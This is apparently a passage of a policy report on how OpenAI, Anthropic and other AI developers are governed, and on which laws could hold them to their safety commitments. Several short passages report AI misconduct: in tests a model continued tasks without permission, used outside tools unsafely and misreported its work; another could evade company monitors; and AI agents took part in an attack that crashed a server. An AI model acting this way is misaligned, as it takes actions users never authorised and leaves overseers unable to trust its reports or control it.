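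He doesn't believe the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly by strengthening its safeguards, slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence with others. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's current practices.

The appointment makes the committee more independent in some ways. Like Kolter, Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he does not share responsibility for its commercial decisions. He also knows enough to challenge a test result without relying on someone else's explanation. His resignation after such a public warning would attract attention, so the company's leaders have a reason to avoid it.

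But Christiano is only one member of a committee, and he still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will stay out of all the center's model evaluations and all its work on OpenAI, so the government will lose his expertise in those areas.

Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the committee this way. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

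### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September, less than three weeks after Christiano's announcement, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within the limits users had authorised and in telling them what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

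Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds details from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult work. OpenAI wanted a model that would persist with a task without exceeding its authority.

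No public evidence shows that the Safety and Security Committee had any part in this decision. Jain, who explained the decision, works for the company's management. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. These accounts, including the statements they quote from Jain, do not mention the committee.

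The committee may have acted in private, or staff may have held the model back because they expected the committee to refuse permission. Even so, the decision isn't evidence that the committee can overrule OpenAI's leaders, because nothing suggests the leaders wanted to release the model. Altman was already calling for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier. The decision does show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes delay a product themselves.

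The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September is harder to judge. It was the first model OpenAI had released at the critical level of hacking ability, so the committee's approval should have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's safeguards and discloses that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try. The overview does not mention the committee. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the safety results for o1, a much less capable model.

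OpenAI could fix this with little effort by publishing, for each major model, whether the committee reviewed it, what evidence the committee saw and what conditions it set. It could leave out details that would help an attacker.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board of directors, holds the company's only Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic described the arrangement in its 2026 registration statement, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

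The Class T share pays nothing and the trustees can't sell it, so they lose no money on it if a safety decision makes Anthropic less valuable. The trust therefore has less financial interest in such decisions than most boards do.

The trust has much less direct power. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as NDTV Profit explains. It would have to elect directors who were prepared to dismiss him or to hold back a model he wanted to release. Electing them takes time, and the decision to release a model could be made before then.

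Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and under the original design trustees elect their successors. The trust is meant to have five members, but Kingston, a professor of business ethics, counted only three in mid-2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston worried that the trust had little expertise on how people might lose control of an AI system. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the registration statement, similarly describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who can't evaluate safety tests depend more on what managers tell them, unless they have their own technical staff.

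The trust has used its power to appoint directors. In May 2025 it chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, citing his leadership experience and philanthropy, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. These appointments show that the trust functions, but not what it would do if it disagreed with management.

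Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Neither is a founder or executive of Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence. But the report doesn't mention any power to stop a release, and two part-time directors would need a lot of help to check the safety of a frontier model.

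### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven founders also have a special share, the single Class F share, held through a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many shares the public buys. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express, so any four can decide. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares and together have the remaining 49.9%.

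The founders own about 10% of Anthropic, but their special share gives them about five times as much voting power as that stake alone would. They can use it to defeat any ordinary proposal from other shareholders and to choose the directors whom the trust doesn't elect.

This power begins to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct or another serious cause.

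The founders also influence who joins the board. Companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange normally need independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board seats. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee. The trust's control of these seats was meant to make the board independent of investors, but it has also let an executive help choose directors. Anthropic's audit and pay committees still consist entirely of independent directors.

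### Counting the votes on Anthropic's board

Reports differ slightly on how Anthropic fills its seven board seats. The Straits Times reported in September that the trust would elect four directors, while shareholders would elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one other person. If so, the trust's directors could outvote the others four to three.

Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a later summary of an Associated Press story, gives the trust a weaker position. It says the trust chooses three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing the fourth requires the nominating committee's consent. The founders are expected to control that committee. thezvi also found that one of the trust's seats was "trickier" than the others. Both counts can be correct, since the trust may formally elect four directors while needing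 consent for one of them.

Suppose the three directors whom the trust chooses alone want to hold back a model, and the three whom the founders can elect want to release it:

| The remaining director | Vote to hold back the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust's three | 4 to 3 | The board stops the release |
| Sides with the founders' three | 3 to 4 | The release goes ahead |
| Is missing because the two sides can't agree on anyone | 3 to 3 | The motion fails |

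The director with the shared seat therefore has the deciding vote. Neither side can easily remove that director on its own, which may make them the most independent member of the board. But the founders' allies can reject a nominee who seems likely to oppose them, while the trust has no similar say over the founders' three seats.

A tie would also usually help the founders, because managers make most day-to-day decisions without a board vote. If the board can't agree to stop a release, managers can go ahead with it. A tie would hurt the founders only when they needed the board's approval, such as for a merger.

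Such a tie is quite possible. By Kingston's count, Anthropic had three directors from each side after a trust-appointed director left in May 2026. But directors don't have to vote with whoever chose them, and they have duties to the company as a whole. A director chosen by the founders could change their mind after a bad test result, and one chosen by the trust could decide the danger was exaggerated.

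The founders may also be able to overrule the trust, since thezvi concludes from the registration statement that they can do so together with the employees. Employees other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. The number of shares each receives depends mostly on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. Needing the employees' support limits the founders, but most of these employees work for the founders and own shares in the company. In 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how strongly employees can back a chief executive against a board.

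### How the two bodies compare

| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The Foundation's board, which overlaps heavily with the company's | The trustees, after the company chose the first group |
| What can it block? | A model's release | Nothing directly; it acts through the directors it elects |
| What information does it get independently? | Kolter and Christiano can observe the company's board, but managers supply much of the information | No independent channel reported |
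| Does it have its own staff and budget? | None reported | None reported |
| What do members gain financially? | No share of the nonprofit's earnings | Nothing from the Class T share |
| Who can change the rules? | The company can rewrite its safety framework; changing the 2025 agreement involves the attorneys general | Founders and employees together can reportedly overrule the trust |
| Has it used its power? | It reviewed o1; it won't say whether it has stopped a release | It has appointed directors, but has had no known dispute with management |

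OpenAI's committee has more power over releases, while Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company's daily business. Neither body is publicly known to have staff who could check what managers tell it. An internal audit unit reporting directly to the committee or the trust would help with those checks and would not require a new share structure.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have nothing comparable to either body. Internal councils like those once named in Google DeepMind's safety framework can give useful advice, but they are part of the management they advise, and executives can reorganise them.

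At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. Directors who opposed him over a model would need his votes to keep their seats. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose June 2026 public offering left power concentrated in Elon Musk. A safety committee at either company would have little protection from the founder, though it could still influence him if he wanted to listen.

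### Whether such bodies give way to profit

Some scholars expect commercial pressure to weaken these arrangements. A scholar of nonprofits writing in Mint points out that OpenAI's stated mission was once to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The version in its latest tax filing omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The scholar takes this as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety, and expects it to be harder to hold the company's directors to account.

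Fried doubts that the missing word will make much difference, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation keeps its veto. He is probably right about the wording, but the Mint article makes a better argument about public benefit corporations in general. It argues that the board itself decides how to weigh the public's interests against investors' and what to report about the results. Directors can move gradually towards profit without breaking any clear rule.

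Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes expensive. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, she asks whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead American companies to loosen their own restrictions. A trust that limits investors' influence can't protect a company from this pressure, because customers can leave no matter who controls the board.

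Other scholars think limiting investors' power offers real protection. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth, so its directors had a duty to shareholders to accept, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the harm to the public before accepting such an offer, which would be valuable if someone with little interest in safety tried to buy a frontier developer. But Gadinis thinks Anthropic's trust has only a limited ability to hold the company to account on safety.

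Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter worry instead that people appointed to protect a company's mission may damage it by going too far. Their example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop selling ice cream through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

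Fried thinks OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake in 2023. They thought they couldn't trust Altman to run a safe company, but he stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left the board, and several safety researchers later left the company. This is a serious warning against acting without enough support, but weaker evidence against giving such directors power at all, because Altman would also have stayed if they had done nothing. With only three companies to study, Fried and Reiter can't separate the effects of the structure from the mistakes of the people in it.

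They prefer Anthropic's design because, as they described it in June 2026, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried expects this threat to keep trustees from going too far while letting them push the company in a safer direction. He accepts that nobody has tested this. The threat could also stop trustees from acting in the cases that matter most, when a safety decision would cost investors a great deal.

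If thezvi's reading of the later registration statement is right, founders and employees now have this kind of check on the trust. They may care less about short-term profit than outside investors do, but they include the people the trust is supposed to oversee.

The debate often treats independence from investors as independence in general. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a columnist objects that ordinary shareholders must trust the seven founders to do the right thing, because shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. The general public has even less say in the company than those shareholders do.

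Anthropic's founders have given some reasons to trust them. They have pledged 80% of their personal shares to charity, which reduces what they would gain by taking risks with safety. But their combined stake was worth about $150 billion at the price of the share sale, so if they split it evenly, each would still keep more than $4 billion after the donations. Anthropic has also limited access to its Mythos model for safety reasons, and has chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it can spend more of its computing power on research and safety. Management made those decisions itself, so they are evidence about the founders' judgement, but they don't show whether anyone could stop the founders if that judgement failed.

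Investors sometimes push for more caution than founders want. The Straits Times notes that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Zuckerberg's extra votes protected him from shareholders who were right about a danger as well as from those who wanted quick profits.

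## Connecting outside enforcement to the board

A safety committee with no staff, or one facing a founder it can't remove, has more influence if ignoring it could get the company into legal trouble. Legislators, attorneys general and courts have created several such risks.

### Disclosing who is responsible for risk

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". If a developer's framework says that its board's safety committee approves every release, a manager who releases a model without that approval exposes the company to a fine for not complying with its framework.

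California's ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith, which also gives internal audit reports some legal weight. A manager who has read in an audit that the company missed a step can hardly claim good faith when announcing that it followed every step. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes but must keep the original text for five years, so investigators can compare the two later.

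Federal officials can also look into misleading statements. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of OpenAI.

California's law is weak here because it doesn't specify what the governance practices must be. OpenAI's two safety documents show how much a company can leave out. OpenAI treats the Preparedness Framework as its main safety policy, and it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two. The Preparedness Framework makes the company's Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.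 The coalition found no such assignment in the Frontier Governance Framework, which also applies mainly to models released outside the company. If managers bypassed the group, California would probably struggle to show that they had broken the framework that counts in law.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more specific. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter, with Anderljung among the vice-chairs. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that developers that sign the code must assign responsibility for risk at five levels, the highest being the "management body in its supervisory function" or another independent body. In most companies this means the board. The lower levels are the executives, the operating teams, and then internal auditors and outside assessors if the company has them. A signatory therefore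 can't leave its directors out, but it could assign the job to directors who know little about AI and rarely discuss it.

Lawmakers could also require a measurable amount of safety work. A California bill from State Senator Josh Becker would make major developers devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the figures and have an independent party verify them, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Directors could cite that minimum to resist cuts to the safety budget. The verifier would have to check whether companies were relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

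### Making an executive answer for it

New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings, PYMNTS reports. The filings would include quarterly reports on how much of its AI research the developer has automated, according to StateScoop. The developer would also have to report within 72 hours any significant increase in a model's risk.

A certificate works mainly by making the signer ask questions first. An officer who could face personal consequences will probably want written confirmation from the people who ran the tests, who will want to check their records before giving it. A missing result is then less likely to go unnoticed as information passes up the company.

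The best-known model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have told the outside auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls and any fraud by managers involved in those controls. An executive who hides such a problem from the committee therefore signs a false certificate. Wilfully certifying a false report carries up to 20 years in prison.

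Anthropic's executives became subject to these rules when its shares began trading in November. Their certificates will cover what the company tells investors about AI risk in its periodic reports. But they will cover only facts that matter to investors, and a skipped safety test might not be one of them.

The phrase "to their knowledge" is a weakness because an executive who avoids hearing bad news can sign with less risk than one who looks for it. The case of HealthSouth, an American hospital company, showed this. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a huge accounting fraud. Richard Scrushy, its chief executive, was the first chief executive tried under the certification rules, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

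Britain's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, deals with this problem better. A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators must approve the manager before they start. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if the manager didn't know about the problem but a competent one would have asked.

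In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't get into their accounts for weeks. A regulator later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank managed its main supplier properly. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. An AI executive who relies on a research lead's assurance that a model has passed its tests is in much the same position. But the fine came five years after the failure, and British regulators have punished few managers this way.

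New York's original RAISE Act included a simple version of this idea by requiring companies to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The 2026 amendment repealed the article containing that requirement, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. If legislators revive the requirement, the person named should be whoever approves releases. Otherwise a company could name a compliance officer with no power over the release date, who would take the blame for someone else's decision.

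### OpenAI's agreement with two states

OpenAI's safety committee has unusual legal backing because the company began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments from the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result substantially better than the company's original plan but still contrary to its charitable mission.

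The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) fixes several points about the Safety and Security Committee:

- The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions.
- The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- OpenAI must warn California's Attorney General before making any material change to the committee's authority.

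On paper, the committee can do more than request a delay, and it may also be able to get its own investigators. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

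The committee has used some of its power. In May 2026 its chair, Zico Kolter, who had earlier declined to discuss the subject, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does some work, but because he also said nobody had pushed back, we can't learn much from it about what would happen if managers refused.

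Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee heard before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity by AI agents to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required", according to the coalition. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The committee's remit includes both the development and release of models, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions that need approval.

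#### Who can enforce it

California's Attorney General can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's Attorney General can also act, because state law makes her the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Members of the public don't have the same right, so an employee or campaign group that suspects a breach can complain to the attorneys general but probably can't sue.

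To help California monitor compliance, OpenAI's senior staff must meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission. The notice gives the state time to ask a judge to intervene, but does not give it a veto.

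The California agreement sets no fines. A judge could order OpenAI to comply and punish it for contempt if it disobeyed, but OpenAI might face little penalty for a breach it had already corrected. Neither side can end the agreement alone, which makes it more durable than a safety framework.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has not used the agreement in his lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but relies on unfair competition and nuisance law. One likely reason he has not used the agreement is that it mostly settles who makes safety decisions, not how safe a test must be. To prove a breach, Bonta might have to show that managers bypassed the committee or that directors put profit ahead of safety.

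Other states could not easily get such an agreement from Google, Meta or Anthropic, which did not begin as charities and don't need an attorney general's consent to reorganise. A legislature could still copy some of the terms, for example by requiring any large developer to warn the state before it weakens its safety committee.

### What shareholders can enforce

Company law gives directors a personal reason to ask about safety. Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious legal and safety problems, and that they must respond to its warnings. If directors fail in either duty, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf.

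For years these suits almost never succeeded, but in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had been warned repeatedly of contamination. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, even though food safety was the most important legal risk for a company that sold only ice cream. By the same reasoning, the directors of a frontier developer should have a system for hearing about dangerous models. In 2023 a Delaware court held that executives have a similar duty, including reporting serious problems upwards.

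Outside regulation strengthens these cases. Delaware's courts readily hold directors responsible for ignoring breaches of law but are reluctant to hold them responsible for business risks that turn out badly. Before SB 53, a director could have called a skipped safety test a business decision, but skipping it before a release now breaks the law if the company's framework requires the test.

Shareholders still have to show that directors acted in bad faith, and a board that receives regular reports but makes poor decisions will usually win. Evidence is also hard to get, because a 2025 amendment to Delaware law largely limits the records shareholders can inspect before suing to formal documents, such as board minutes. Any money recovered normally goes to the company, often from its insurers, and is based on the company's losses rather than the public's. Delaware corporate law also doesn't cover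 some developers, since SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

In Delaware, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation can sue to enforce its duty to balance profit against its purpose. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. The people the company is supposed to benefit have no right to sue as beneficiaries.

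Anthropic's stock market listing therefore made it much easier for its shareholders to sue. The value of its founders' stake implies that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake would be about $30 billion. Now a pension fund with $2 million in shares can sue. OpenAI is still private, and its nonprofit's stake of about 26% was worth close to $200 billion in September. Shareholders would need 2% of the company to sue, or about $15 billion in shares, and most who own that much invested to make money.

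Even a shareholder who qualifies to sue would struggle to win. Delaware law protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and reached a balance that some person of sound judgement could approve. OpenAI's company charter is stricter on safety because it forbids directors to consider shareholders' profits at all, but outsiders would still have to find out what the directors had considered.

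### Should good governance earn lighter supervision?

Some people argue that a developer with strong internal oversight should face fewer inspections and less paperwork. Its own staff, they say, understand the models best and can check them every day, while a regulator with a few dozen specialists can look closely at only a few decisions. Lighter regulation would also give companies a reason to pay for a good audit unit. The EU already offers a mild version of this. According to CSET, developers that sign the EU's code of practice have a lighter administrative burden than those that prove compliance in other ways. CSET adds that the code's safety chapter demands far more than current industry practice.

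Others reply that if having a committee or audit unit earns a company more lenient treatment, managers will create one that looks good to officials but doesn't challenge management. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, for example, cites Boeing in arguing against letting companies assess themselves.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that American banks with stronger and more independent risk managers before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. Their finding is good evidence that internal oversight can work, although those banks may also have been more careful in other ways. It does not show that supervisors could safely have monitored them less closely.

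Regulators tested that second idea when they let banks with approved risk systems use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against losses. The banks knew their risks best, but the rules gave them an incentive to understate them. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that banks in Germany did so systematically, and that those that gained the most from it understated their risks more.

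#### Boeing's delegated certification

Aviation shows how this can go wrong even when insiders have official duties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees, while on the manufacturer's payroll, inspect and approve parts of a design on its behalf. The agency has relied on such people for decades, during which flying became much safer. It couldn't do all the work itself, and by 2004 people outside the agency were doing more than 90% of its certification work.

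Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing also wanted to sell the aircraft without airlines needing expensive new training for their pilots. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that this commercial pressure contributed to poor scrutiny of the control system. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

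Congressional investigators later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did the FAA's work said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The FAA had delegated the checking to Boeing and also relied on the company for much of the knowledge it needed to notice that the checking had failed.

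Shareholders sued Boeing's directors under *Caremark*, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsman for the employees who certify aircraft. Company law therefore strengthened the link between those employees and the board, but only after both crashes.

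The FAA's response offers a better model for lighter supervision. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX and issued them all itself. In September 2025 it began alternating weeks with Boeing. The agency can compare the results and take over again if Boeing's work gets worse.

An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer for every internal audit finding from the past year, choose ten, and trace what managers did about each. A company that had fixed the problems promptly could then file fewer routine reports. The regulator should keep its powers to test models and inspect records without warning, because it would need them to find out whether internal oversight had weakened.

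Relaxing supervision of a company makes sense only after someone has checked that the company deserves it. The United States currently has little supervision to relax. No state can yet require an outside audit, and California's officials have no routine way to find out whether a developer's internal controls work.

### When an auditor finds a skipped test

Suppose a California developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for the ability to evade monitoring. Its staff skip the test for one model because the previous model passed and the computers are busy. On Monday, an internal auditor notices that the result is missing. The company plans to release the model on Thursday.

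Without outside rules, the auditor reports the risk to the head of audit, who tells the board's audit committee. The directors can order a delay, but if they decide the risk is small, the release goes ahead and nobody outside the company has to know.

On Monday, the company has not yet broken its promise under SB 53, because it still has three days to run the test. It also does not have to tell the state, since a missing test is not a critical safety incident. But by Thursday it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It can delay the release, leave the test out of the report, or falsely imply that it ran the test. If it leaves the test out, outsiders could notice. Lying would be a second violation, and the auditor's memo would make it almost impossible for the company to claim good faith.

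In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly complained that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could see that a document was missing, but if a report had described the company's testing in general terms, they could not have told that a test was missing from it.

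The other links would each add some pressure before Thursday:

| Link | Who should learn about the gap | Who can stop the release | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside rule | Whoever the company's procedures name | Managers or the board | None from outside |
| California SB 53 | The public, if the company's report is honest and detailed | Managers or the board | A fine of up to $1 million |
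| Officer certification | The officer who has to sign | That officer, if the company can't release without a signature | A penalty for the company, and for the officer if the law provides one |
| An agreement like OpenAI's | The safety committee, when it reviews the model | The safety committee | A court order, then contempt if the company disobeys |
| Delaware company law | The directors | The board | Damages, if the directors ignored the warning in bad faith and the company lost money |

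Of the bodies in the table, only the safety committee has a clear legal power to stop the release against the chief executive's wishes without first winning a vote of the company's board. But it must hear about the missing test before Thursday to do so. OpenAI's agreement entitles the committee's chair to the safety information that the company's board receives, so if managers kept the auditor's memo from that board, they could keep it from him too. The auditor therefore needs a right to contact the committee directly.

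The officer's certificate would help most if the company had to file it before releasing a model. If the officer only had to certify a quarterly report, the model might be in use for two months before anyone asked for a signature. Shareholders would act even later, usually after an accident had reduced the value of their shares.

If the auditor found the gap a week after the release, the company would already have broken its framework, but SB 53 would still not require it to tell the state. The company could quietly run the test and hope for a good result. The auditor could report the breach to the Attorney General with some protection from retaliation, but might lose the trust of colleagues whose cooperation every future audit needs. Bank examiners routinely read internal audit reports, so auditors don't have to make this choice. An AI law could likewise require developers to send the regulator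 any finding that a required test was missing, along with the board's decision on how to respond.
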